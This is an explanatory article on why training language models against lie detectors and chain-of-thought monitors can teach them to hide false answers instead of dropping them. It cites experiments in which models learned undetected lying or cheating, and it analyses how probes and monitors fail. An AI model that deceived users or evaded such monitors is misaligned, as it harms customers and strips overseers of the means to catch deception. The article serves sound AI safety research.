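# Why evading a detector is usually cheaper for an optimiser than removing the detected property

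## What is the difference between evading a detector and removing what it detects?

Developers train a language model by scoring what it does and gradually adjusting its internal numbers to raise the score. Part of the score can come from a detector, an automatic check for something the developers do not want, such as lying or cheating on a task. Training then pushes the detector's reading down. The reading can fall because the model has stopped lying or because it now lies in a way the detector misses. Developers who look only at the detector cannot tell these cases apart, although in the second they have lost their means of finding the lies. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people turn it into a target.

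### A shop assistant and its lie detector

Suppose a phone maker uses a language model as a shop assistant. The model has each phone's specification sheet in its input, and customers rate its answers. Customers like good news, so training on their ratings has taught the model to sometimes say that a phone will survive a swimming pool when the sheet rules this out. The maker then trains the model further, with a lie detector's output included in the score.

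The *property* is what the maker wants the detector to find, and its definition must not mention the detector. Here, an answer has the property if the specification sheet contradicts it, so anyone with the sheet can check whether an answer has the property, whatever the detector shows. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports a real experiment of this type and uses the same criterion, counting a response as deceptive if the earlier context directly contradicts it.

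A model can answer falsely without lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a common definition under which a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. A model that has learned to call the sky green may sincerely believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex with no belief behind them, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained as test cases for auditing. For most of the families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly concealing.

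So what counts as removing the property depends on which property we choose. If further training convinced the shop assistant that the phone is waterproof, it would stop lying but still give false answers. The maker cares about the false answers, so they are the property in this example.

A *detector* is any function that reads part of a system, or of its output, and returns a score for whether the property is present. The shop assistant's detector reads *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes a piece of text. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on such numbers. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

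score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. To fit the probe, researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest answers and choose the w and b that best separate the two groups. One probe that Cooney and colleagues test is trained on factual statements that the model reads under instructions either to be honest or to deceive. At run time, it averages its score over the words of the reply. Another is used after the reply, when the researchers ask the model whether it lied and the probe reads the activations at the word "yes" or "no". Such probes can do well on the material they are built for. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports a best accuracy of more than 90% in telling deceptive arguments from honest ones.

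Detectors can also read text. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A *chain-of-thought monitor* is a detector, usually another language model, that reads this reasoning. Cooney and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro both the reasoning and the answer, had it rate from 0 to 10 its confidence that the other model had lied, and counted 8 or more as a detection. They used the monitor only to check finished models. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a model against such a monitor, and found that it learned to cheat without showing the intention in its reasoning.

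An *optimiser* is any process that changes a system step by step to improve a score. The two that matter most here are gradient descent and reinforcement learning. *Gradient descent* calculates which direction of change in each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) would improve the score, moves them all slightly that way, and repeats. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and an update makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. Gradient descent usually performs that update too, but with different information. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda uses this difference to distinguish two ways of training with a probe. Developers can put the probe's score into the function that gradient descent improves, so that the calculation runs through the probe and shows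 directly which changes in the activations would lower its score. Or they can add the score to the reward, in which case the model has to happen upon an answer with a lower probe score before training can reinforce it.

### Four outcomes and two readings

A probe outputs a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags an answer. A lower threshold catches more false answers but also flags more true ones. The *true positive rate* is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold, and they need to be read together because a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues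 replicated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the 96% to 73.2%.

If 50 of 1,000 answers in the shop are false, then at those corrected rates the detector flags about 37 of the 50 and misses 13. It also flags nine or ten of the 950 true answers. Every answer falls into one cell of this table.

| | Detector fires | Detector silent |
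|---|---|---|
| **Property present** (the sheet contradicts the answer) | A false answer, caught. Training penalises it. | A false answer, missed. No penalty. |
| **Property absent** (the answer agrees with the sheet) | A true answer, wrongly flagged. Training penalises it. | A true answer, passed. No penalty. |

Removal and evasion both lower the detector's score. *Removal* moves the model's answers from the top left cell to the bottom right, where the property is gone. *Evasion* moves them from the top left to the top right, where the property remains but the detector misses it. The term "evasion" describes where the answers end up and does not imply a plan to deceive anyone. Evasion can also happen without any new kind of answer. The 13 missed answers were in the top right cell before the maker trained against the detector, and an optimiser only has to make answers like those more common.

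The penalty depends only on the detector's reading, not on whether the answer is true. Write the score that training improves as R − λD, where R is the customers' rating, D is the detector's reading and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Two answers with the same D lose the same amount, even if the specification sheet contradicts only one of them. Running gradient descent through the probe gives a finer signal but does not solve this, because it calculates the parameter change that lowers D fastest without using the sheet. Low readings and true answers mostly go together at the outset, so training that lowers the readings may also make more answers true. The detector's accuracy before training does not settle whether that correlation will last during training.

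The detector is silent in both cells, so only R, the rest of the score, separates them. R is higher for the false yes because customers prefer it to the true no, and that preference is how the habit arose.

A detector can also become less accurate without any training against it. Cooney and colleagues measured their detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, on which guessing scores 0.5. Their follow-up probe, which asks "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on models prompted to hide what they had concluded about the user's gender. On models that had learned in training to conceal this or other behaviours, its median score was 0.65, even though the researchers fitted a fresh probe to each model. They considered the drop consistent with an effect of the training itself. The older probe design scored 0.52 on the trained models, but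 it was also near chance on the prompted ones, so it may simply never have covered this sort of concealment. If a detector flags nothing, the shop's maker therefore has several possible explanations to consider besides honesty.

### What a change costs

During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for drifting from a fixed *reference model*, usually a copy saved just before this stage of training. They subtract from the reward an amount that grows with the gap between the two models' output probabilities. The usual form is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training then maximises R − β × KL, where R is the original reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

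The *cost* of a change follows from this. It is the reward that the model forfeits plus the distance that it moves from where it started, in whatever measure the training method penalises:

cost = reward forfeited + β × distance moved

Cundy and Gleave set the reward at 2 for a false answer that escapes the detector, 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false answer that the detector catches, so removal forfeits 1 relative to evasion. Suppose, for illustration, that evasion requires awkward new phrasing at a distance of 5, while honesty lies at a distance of 2. The total penalty is the forfeited reward plus β times the distance. With β at 0.1, this is 0.5 for evasion and 1.2 for removal. With β at 0.5, it is 2.5 for evasion and 2 for removal. The penalties are equal when β is one third, and removal has the lower penalty above that. If a slight rewording at a distance of 1 is enough to evade the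 detector, evasion has the lower penalty at every β.

Whether the optimiser evades the detector or removes the property therefore depends on how much the model gives up by losing the property and how far it has to move to hide the property from the detector. Nanda makes a similar comparison, writing that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. He argues that if a model can do well on its task only by breaking the detector, the detector has to be very robust. If the model has another acceptable way to do the task, breaking the detector only has to be harder than adopting that alternative, which is a much weaker requirement.

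### Yudkowsky's statement

The best-known formulation of the problem, item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, predates most of the experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *AGI Ruin* in 2022 as a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Item 27 concerns detectors of "unaligned thoughts", meaning thoughts that run against what the system's makers want. Yudkowsky writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and that training against such a detector selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

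The statement includes both removal and evasion, each qualified by "partially", but it doesn't give their proportions or the conditions under which one would outweigh the other. The surrounding list leaves little doubt that he is pessimistic, but the statement would be true whether training produced 90% honesty and 10% concealment or the reverse.

Later writers disagree about the likely balance between evasion and removal. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, thinks that straightforwardly training language models against interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless the tools become good enough to detect every problematic thought. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) accepts the danger but tentatively favours training against some detectors, provided that they are varied and that developers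 keep others back for checking. Nanda thinks the question should be tested by experiment.

A more exact version of Yudkowsky's claim is that evading a detector is usually, but not always, a smaller change than removing what it detects. Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, shows what the stronger claim, that evasion is always the smaller change, would require. He imagines an alignment test where every misaligned model that fails is very close, in parameter space, to a misaligned model that passes. If training penalises failing the test, he expects detectable misalignment to become undetectable misalignment and little else to change. He admits that this is intuition, because nobody can be sure what path gradient descent will take once the penalty has altered the landscape. The closeness of the passing model is an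 assumption of his example and would have to be checked for a real detector.

### Better paid or easier to reach

Calling evasion "cheaper" can mean two things, and arguments about detectors often switch between them. The first is that, among all the models training could in principle produce, one that evades the detector scores higher than one that has lost the property. The second is that training, which starts from the present model and moves in small steps, is likely to reach an evading model before one that has lost the property.

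Training does not always find the behaviour with the highest reward. Byrnes gives an example in a footnote to his discussion of a brain-like design, in which rewards change what a system wants but do not directly change what it believes. The system has a deceptive plan that sets off the detector, and a different deceptive plan would avoid detection and get more reward. If the system ever tries the second plan by accident, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. A partial version of that plan may also get slightly more reward, and training can then move gradually towards the full version. But if the system never tries either, there is nothing to reinforce, and the higher reward has no effect. Something similar can happen with ordinary language models. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie remained the answer with the highest reward throughout, but some of the training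 runs ended in honest models.

Training can also lead to evasion when honesty would score higher. Suppose the shop assistant finds a hedged, roundabout yes that the detector misses, but customers like it slightly less than a plain no. Training may still settle on the hedged yes if it is only a few small changes from the assistant's current answers and every path from the hedged yes to the plain no passes through answers that score worse than either.

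The reason a model became honest affects whether it will stay honest. If evasion earned little reward, the model should stay honest when its developers train it for longer, as long as the rewards stay the same. But if the model is honest only because training never produced the evasive answer, a longer run, or one that tries a wider range of answers, may produce it.

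## Why can many different internal states give the same detector reading?

The activations at one layer of a language model are often a list of 4,096 numbers. A probe reduces this list to a single score, the weighted sum w · h + b. Many different lists give the same score, so much can change inside the model without changing the probe's reading.

### Counting the free directions

The principle is the same with two activations as with 4,096. If the probe's weights are (2, 1) and b is 0, the activations (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 5) and (0, 7) all score 7. These points lie on a straight line, and moving the state along that line doesn't change the score.

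In general, adding a change δ to the activations alters the weighted sum by w · δ. The reading stays the same whenever

w · δ = 0

Fixing the probe's reading gives one equation in 4,096 unknowns, so its solutions form a flat space of 4,095 dimensions. The reading changes only when the state moves along the probe's weight vector w, so a step in a random direction barely affects it. On average, only 1/4,096 of the step's squared length lies along w, so a random step of length 1 typically shifts the weighted sum about as much as a step of length 1/64 along w.

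Each further probe adds an equation. If no probe's weights are a linear combination of the others', k probes leave 4,096 − k free dimensions, so a hundred probes still leave 3,996. The readings can also vary, because the model passes as long as they stay below the threshold. With a single linear probe, every state on one side of a flat boundary passes.

With a nonlinear detector, such as a small neural network, the states that share a score form a curved surface instead of a flat space. If the detector is smooth and some small change in the activations would alter its score, the nearby states with the same score form a surface of 4,095 dimensions. With k such detectors, each sensitive to a direction that the others do not cover, the surface has 4,096 − k dimensions. An exception is a detector that returns the distance from one approved state, because only that state would score zero. In practice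 such a detector would need some tolerance, so every state within a certain distance would pass. Those states would fill a region of 4,096 dimensions, but the region could be tiny, because the dimension count gives only the number of independent directions in which a state can move, not how far it can go.

The same reasoning applies to a detector that reads text, even though it has no dimensions to count. A monitor that gives whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, like the one Cooney and colleagues used, sorts every possible transcript into just 11 groups.

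Evasion is possible only if some of the states with a low reading still have the property. The existence of many states with the same reading doesn't guarantee this. For example, countless arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, but rearranging the molecules can't make a good thermometer give a false reading, because the thermometer responds to their average energy of motion, which is what the temperature of a gas is. In the shop assistant example, whether any low-reading states still have the property depends on how many ways a model can give false answers, which can't be determined from the dimension count.

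### One property, many realisations

Philosophers of mind debate a similar idea called *multiple realizability*, the thesis that one kind of mental state can occur in many physically different forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1967 against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their brains differ so much that Putnam thought it very unlikely that one physical state accompanies pain in all of them. He also used imagined examples, such as silicon androids and Martians full of green slime.

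Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to the relation between whole sciences. A law connecting pain to physics would have to list every physical realisation of pain, joined by "or", and Fodor thought it overwhelmingly likely that such a list would not count as a single kind of thing in any physical science.

False answers in the phone shop fit this pattern. Their definition doesn't specify what happens inside the model, but a probe learns only what distinguishes the examples it was fitted to. In Fodor's terms, the internal states that can produce a false answer form a list of unknown length, and the probe covers only some of them.

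Several objections to Putnam and Fodor are also relevant to detectors. David Lewis replied that identities between mental and physical states hold within a domain, so pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can differ from week to week. Jaegwon Kim developed this into "local" reductions, each valid for one type of structure. A probe's makers need only a local match, since they only want to read their own model. But training against the probe changes the model, so the pattern they found before training may no longer match the property they want to detect.

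Lawrence Shapiro questioned whether the supposed realisations really differ. He argued that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realisations of a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. The definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise requires "relevantly different" physical realisers. But a detector's reading can depend on differences that don't affect function. A magnet used to find corkscrews, for example, would miss the aluminium one. So evasion can succeed with less variety than Putnam's argument needed.

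Another objection gives more reason to think detectors can work. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a state has to do limits what it can be made of, and that the brain's functions are so intertwined that they leave far fewer alternatives than Putnam supposed. In a well-known experiment, researchers redirected ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see, but much worse than normal ferrets, and the rewired region had developed some of the anatomy of normal visual cortex. If lying is like this, a model that lies in a new way may lie less well and so earn less reward, and its new activations may resemble the old ones enough for a probe to catch them.

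The philosophers' main dispute, over whether psychology reduces to neuroscience, makes no difference to a detector. The Martian example is also irrelevant here. A merely possible realisation can refute a claim of strict identity, but an optimiser needs one it can reach from the model it has.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) quantified this idea in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. They modelled a small group of lobster neurons in which three types of cell fire bursts in turn, producing a regular three-part rhythm. Their simplified circuit had three neurons and seven connections. They simulated every combination of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each connection, ranging from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. They then counted the circuits that met increasingly strict requirements.

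| Requirement on the rhythm | Circuits that meet it |
|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 |
| The three neurons burst in the right order | 4,047,375 (20%) |
| All 15 measures of the rhythm fall within the range recorded from 99 lobsters | 452,516 (2.2%) |
| All 15 measures differ by less than 10% from those of one chosen circuit | 534, 633 or 207, for a fast, a medium and a slow circuit |

The stricter requirements reduced the number of circuits far more than their variety. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a rhythm within the lobsters' range. Even in the last row, where the rhythms are nearly identical, most connections varied over the whole range the researchers tested.

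Also, in a perfectly regular rhythm, all 15 measures can be calculated from six values: the cycle length, the three burst lengths and two delays. The circuit has ten settings, so one would expect that different combinations of settings could produce the same six values.

One connection was an exception. Its strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits within the lobsters' range, although the simulations included strengths up to 100. If the rhythm is the property and the detector measures the strength of one connection, most connections would make poor detectors, because circuits can have the rhythm whether those connections are weak or strong. The exceptional connection would be much harder to evade, because strengthening it makes almost any circuit lose the rhythm.

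In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to re-examine the claim that real lobsters' circuits vary this much. That dispute is about real lobsters, but the argument here requires only that very different settings can produce the same rhythm, which later simulations also found. The circuits in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* came from an evolutionary search rather than from trying every combination. They all fired in the same order with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

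### Equal test scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same thing in trained networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on test data of the same kind as their training data. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier that is small and old by today's standards, changing only the seed that fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard score gave little indication of how well it would do on the pixelated images.

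D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96% and 96.5% on the test. They then measured how far each version relied on gender stereotypes about professions, by correlating its behaviour with the share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Developers who saw only the test scores could not have distinguished the models at the two ends of that range.

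These results go further than the lobster circuits in one respect, because ordinary training produced the different models without anyone searching a grid for them. But the variety was limited, since none of the 100 versions had a correlation near zero. A model can in principle resolve the pronouns without any stereotype, because the wording of each test sentence is enough to identify the right person.

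### One network, thousands of explanations

Some detectors rely on an explanation of how a network produces its behaviour, and monitor the part that the explanation identifies. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain that behaviour by working out which algorithm the network's internal parts carry out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual standards single out one explanation for a given behaviour. They borrowed the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

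Their main example is a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for the researchers to test every *circuit*, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links input to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations, or about 45,500 interpretations in all.

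They also worked in the opposite direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. A group counted as a match only if changing its neurons affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both algorithms.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logical operations at once reduced this number, up to about four operations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

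This experiment shows a risk in building a detector from an explanation. The part of the network that the detector monitors may be only one of several that can produce the behaviour, and if training suppresses that part, another may take over. The experiment does not show a network evading a detector, because the network stays fixed and only the explanations change. It is also unclear how often another part would take over. With only six hidden neurons, the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and suppressing a neuron that many of them share could disable all of those at once.

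### A large set can be far away

An optimiser starts from one particular model, so how far away the passing states are matters more than how many there are. In a hypothetical model, lying too depends on a single direction in the activations, and the model lies whenever its state is above a threshold along that direction. The probe reads its own direction, which may or may not be close to the lying direction. The model's current state is 1 unit above the probe's threshold and half a unit above the lying threshold. The table gives the shortest move that gets the state past the probe, both when the model still lies afterwards and when it doesn't.

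| Angle between the two directions | Distance to pass and still lie | Distance to pass and stop lying |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1.12 |
| 60° | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 3.0 | 1 |
| 1° | 28.7 | 1 |

In every row, the states that pass while lying fill a region of 4,096 dimensions. This region is slightly nearer than honesty in the first row and almost 29 times as far away as honesty in the last, so we can't tell from the number of dimensions which is closer. MacDermott assumes something like the first row in the imagined alignment test.

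Training also cannot set a real model's activations freely. It adjusts parameters, and the same parameters produce the activations for every input. A parameter change that moves the state in a harmless direction on questions about swimming pools may make answers about batteries worse. Some of the 4,095 directions may therefore be hard or impossible to use.

Even when many solutions are equally good, training will not necessarily visit all of them. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a simulated epidemic. In the early weeks, one can estimate only the epidemic's growth rate from case numbers. This rate equals the daily transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the length of infection in days. A transmission rate of 0.3 with a five-day infection gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a rate of 0.2 with a ten-day infection. Such pairs fit the early data equally well but can predict peaks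 that differ by orders of magnitude. Which pair gradient descent returns depends on its starting value.

Prinz and colleagues tested each circuit separately instead of starting from one and changing it, so their search cannot show whether a lobster could get from one working circuit to another by small steps without losing the rhythm.

Another of D'Amour and colleagues' experiments provides the best evidence here that training can reach such alternatives. They took one image classifier already trained on 300 million pictures and trained 30 copies of it further, varying only the random seed and the starting values of the newly added weights. The standard deviation of the 30 models' accuracy was 0.1 points on the standard test but 1.9 points on low-contrast images. Further training of one network thus produced models with nearly the same score but different behaviour. But this training didn't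 favour any particular behaviour on low-contrast images, whereas a detector's penalty pushes the model in a particular direction.

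## Why does training tend to stop at the nearest state that passes?

A penalty on the detector's reading pushes a model towards lower readings, and the push weakens as those readings fall. If developers run gradient descent through a probe with score s, the push is proportional to s(1 − s), so it is about 25 times weaker at a score of 0.01 than at 0.5. If they penalise only the answers that the detector flags, the push ends when nothing is flagged. The rest of the training objective penalises any change that loses reward. Training therefore tends to settle at a passing state that the model can reach with little loss of reward, and the size of that loss depends on the direction in which the model moves.

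### The least-cost change

Suppose training has to lower the detector's score by an amount c. Let Δ be the change in the model's state, with one entry for each direction in which the state can move. Let w be the detector's gradient, which gives the rise in the score per unit of movement in each direction. For a linear probe, leaving out the final σ, w is just the list of weights. The change has to satisfy

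wᵀΔ = −c

where wᵀΔ is another way to write the weighted sum w · Δ. Among all the changes that satisfy this, we want the one with the lowest cost, measured as

½ΔᵀMΔ

The matrix M sets the penalty for moving the model in each direction. In the simplest case, M has one number per direction, and the total penalty is half the sum of each number times the square of the movement in that direction. Using squares is a reasonable approximation for small changes if earlier training has already brought the model to a peak of the reward, because the reward is flat at the peak and falls with the square of the distance from it. A KL penalty grows in the same way near the reference model.

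At the cheapest change, every direction must give the same fall in score for the last bit of cost. Otherwise, moving a little less in one direction and a little more in another would achieve the same fall for less. In symbols, MΔ must be a multiple of w, so Δ = −μM⁻¹w for some number μ. Putting this into the requirement gives μ = c/(wᵀM⁻¹w), and therefore

Δ = −c · M⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w)

If M is diagonal, multiplying by M⁻¹ divides each direction's weight by the diagonal entry for that direction. Each direction's share of the fall is then proportional to its squared weight divided by that entry.

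Suppose the shop assistant's state has only two directions. One is the property, the falseness of its answers. The other is a breezy sales tone, which happened to accompany the false answers in the examples used to fit the probe. The tone is a correlate that the assistant doesn't need, because customers care about good news and not about the tone it comes in. The probe's weights on the property and the tone are w = (0.9, 0.436). Their squares are 0.81 and 0.19, so 81% of the squared weight is on the property, and the probe looks fairly good. But moving along the property is penalised 100 times as heavily as moving the same distance along the tone, so M = diag(100, 1).

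With c = 1, M⁻¹w is (0.009, 0.436), and wᵀM⁻¹w is 0.0081 + 0.1901, or about 0.198. The smallest sufficient change, as measured by M, is therefore Δ = (−0.045, −2.20). The tone contributes 0.436 × 2.20 = 0.96 to the fall in the score, or about 96% of it. The property contributes only 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.04, so the answers are almost as false as before.

If M is the identity matrix, both directions have a weight of 1, the smallest change that passes is (−0.9, −0.436), and the property accounts for 81% of the fall. Every row of this table uses the same probe, and only the property's weight changes.

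| Price of the property (tone = 1) | Movement along the property | Share of the fall from the property | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 81% | 0.50 |
| 4.3 | 0.55 | 50% | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 30% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4% | 2.52 |

In the last row, getting the whole fall in the probe's score from the property would incur a penalty of 61.7, about 24 times the smallest penalty that achieves the same fall. Even if a more accurate probe had 99% of its squared weight on the property, half of the fall would still come from the tone when changing the property is penalised 100 times as heavily as changing the tone.

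Increasing the penalty doesn't change the mixture either. If training subtracts λ times the score instead of requiring a fixed fall, the best change is −λM⁻¹w, which points in the same direction. A larger λ moves the assistant further in that direction, with 96% still coming from the tone.

All of this holds only while w and M stay roughly constant. Once the assistant's tone is flat, making it less breezy becomes difficult or impossible, and any further fall in the score has to come from somewhere else, possibly from reducing the property. So the formula describes the start of training better than the end, especially if passing the detector requires a large fall in the score.

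### The distance built into gradient descent

The derivation assumes that training favours the smallest change, but developers don't always penalise distance from the starting point. Gradient descent can stay close to that point even without a penalty. Researchers call this *implicit bias*, the tendency of a training method to reach certain solutions rather than others that would score equally well.

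The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses an example with two parameters, a and b, and a single data point, which the model fits perfectly whenever a + 2b = 1. Starting from (1, 1), gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.2), the closest solution to the start. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so the parameters move in a straight line along that direction until they reach a solution. They never move at right angles to it, because doing so would not change the error. Similarly, with any number of examples, gradient descent on a linear model never moves in a direction that leaves its predictions on the training data unchanged, so if it reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one nearest its starting point in straight-line distance.

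Gunasekar and colleagues prove that *mirror descent*, a generalisation of gradient descent, ends at the solution nearest to the start under a measure of distance that the algorithm's designer chooses. One such measure is ½ΔᵀMΔ. If M weights movement in a by 100 and movement in b by 1, mirror descent from (1, 1) ends near (0.995, 0.002). This fits the data point just as well as (0.6, 0.2), but nearly all the movement is now in b. The choice of algorithm can therefore determine M even when the score does not include distance.

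In the shop example, the property accounted for 81% of the fall when M was the identity. A preference for nearby solutions therefore favours evasion only when the property is harder to change than the detector's other inputs.

Real prices are hard to see from the probe, because gradient descent moves parameters while the probe reads activations. Let the matrix J record how far each activation moves per unit of change in each parameter. The smallest parameter change that lowers the probe's score by c then changes the activations by

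−c · JJᵀw / (wᵀJJᵀw)

This is the earlier formula with JJᵀ in place of M⁻¹. An activation direction is easy to change if small parameter changes can move the activations a long way along it, even if the probe gives that direction little weight.

Neural networks are not linear, but a weaker version of the result holds for some of them. In *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) study networks that have more parameters than training examples and are trained to reduce squared error. They assume that, near the starting point, how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the parameters stays between a lower limit α and an upper limit β, and that this response changes little as the parameters move. Gradient descent then reaches zero error at a point at most 4β/α times as far from the start as the nearest solution is. The same limit applies to the total length of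 its path.

The theorem is more informative when the ratio β/α is small. Suppose an evading model lies at a distance of 1, an honest model lies at 20, and both have zero error. If β/α is 2, training can't end more than 8 units away, which rules out the honest model. If β/α is 10, the limit is 40 and the theorem allows either outcome. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that a smaller learning rate removes the factor of 4, which would lower that limit to 10 and rule out the honest model again. They also note that adding training examples can only increase the ratio.

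### Why the theorems do not settle the matter for large models

Training a large language model violates most of these assumptions. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi apply their theorem to shallow networks, and it requires the network's output to depend on its parameters in nearly the same way throughout training. A deep network that develops new internal features doesn't meet this requirement. In reinforcement learning, the targets also change, because the model produces its own training examples, which change as it learns.

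Whether training has an endpoint also depends on the loss function. Squared error reaches its minimum when the fit is perfect. A loss such as the logistic loss, which developers use to train classifiers, keeps falling as the parameters grow and never reaches a minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues explain that the parameters of a linear model then grow without limit, and only their direction converges. A penalty on a probe's score after σ behaves similarly, because the score can approach zero but never reach it. If nothing opposed the penalty, training would keep changing the parameters, more and more slowly, and there would be no nearest endpoint at which to stop.

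Where training stops can also depend on the algorithm. Gunasekar and colleagues found that some methods don't reach the solution that is nearest by the measure of distance one would expect. For some, the endpoint depends on the step size or on momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next. The step size matters for AdaGrad, for example, which adjusts the step separately for each parameter, as does Adam, the usual choice for large language models. *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026) cites work showing that training can also favour different solutions in two linear networks with different architectures, even though both can represent exactly the same functions.

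The theorems make a preference for nearby solutions plausible in large models but don't guarantee it. The evidence has to come from experiments, and most of the relevant ones involve reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning starts from what the model already does

Another reason training tends to stop nearby is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model happens to produce. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, so a rare answer may not appear.

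Suppose that when customers ask about swimming pools, the shop assistant gives a plain false yes 90% of the time, a hedged false yes 8% of the time and an honest no 2% of the time. The detector catches only the plain yes. If training draws eight answers per question, a hedged yes appears at least once in about 49% of the groups and an honest no in about 15%, so training reinforces the hedged yes more often. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, making the hedged yes more common also tends to lower the probability of any answer that did not appear in the group.

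If the reward is 1 for passing the detector and 0 for failing, one way to earn it every time is to keep drawing answers until one passes. The resulting answers are 80% hedged yeses and 20% honest noes, the same four-to-one ratio as before. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, of all the distributions of answers that always pass, this one is closest to the original in KL divergence. Its distance is 2.30, compared with 2.53 for always giving the hedged yes and 3.91 for always giving the honest no.

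Shenfeld and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning converges to the nearest model that always passes, even without a KL penalty. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a family of models with a convenient mathematical form, which neural networks generally lack. They say that real training may therefore not reach exactly the nearest model.

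Training doesn't always favour lying, because the outcome depends on which passing answer is more common at the start. If the assistant had started with 8% honest noes and 2% hedged yeses, the same training would have produced honest answers 80% of the time. But customers rate a false yes that escapes the detector more highly than an honest no, so longer training would shift the remaining honest answers towards the hedged yes as well.

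Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea by comparing reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to copy answers supplied by someone else. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had moved less in KL divergence and forgotten less of what they could do before.

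To find out what determined the forgetting, the researchers trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so the network could be right in many ways. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Changes in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on how the researchers measured them. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

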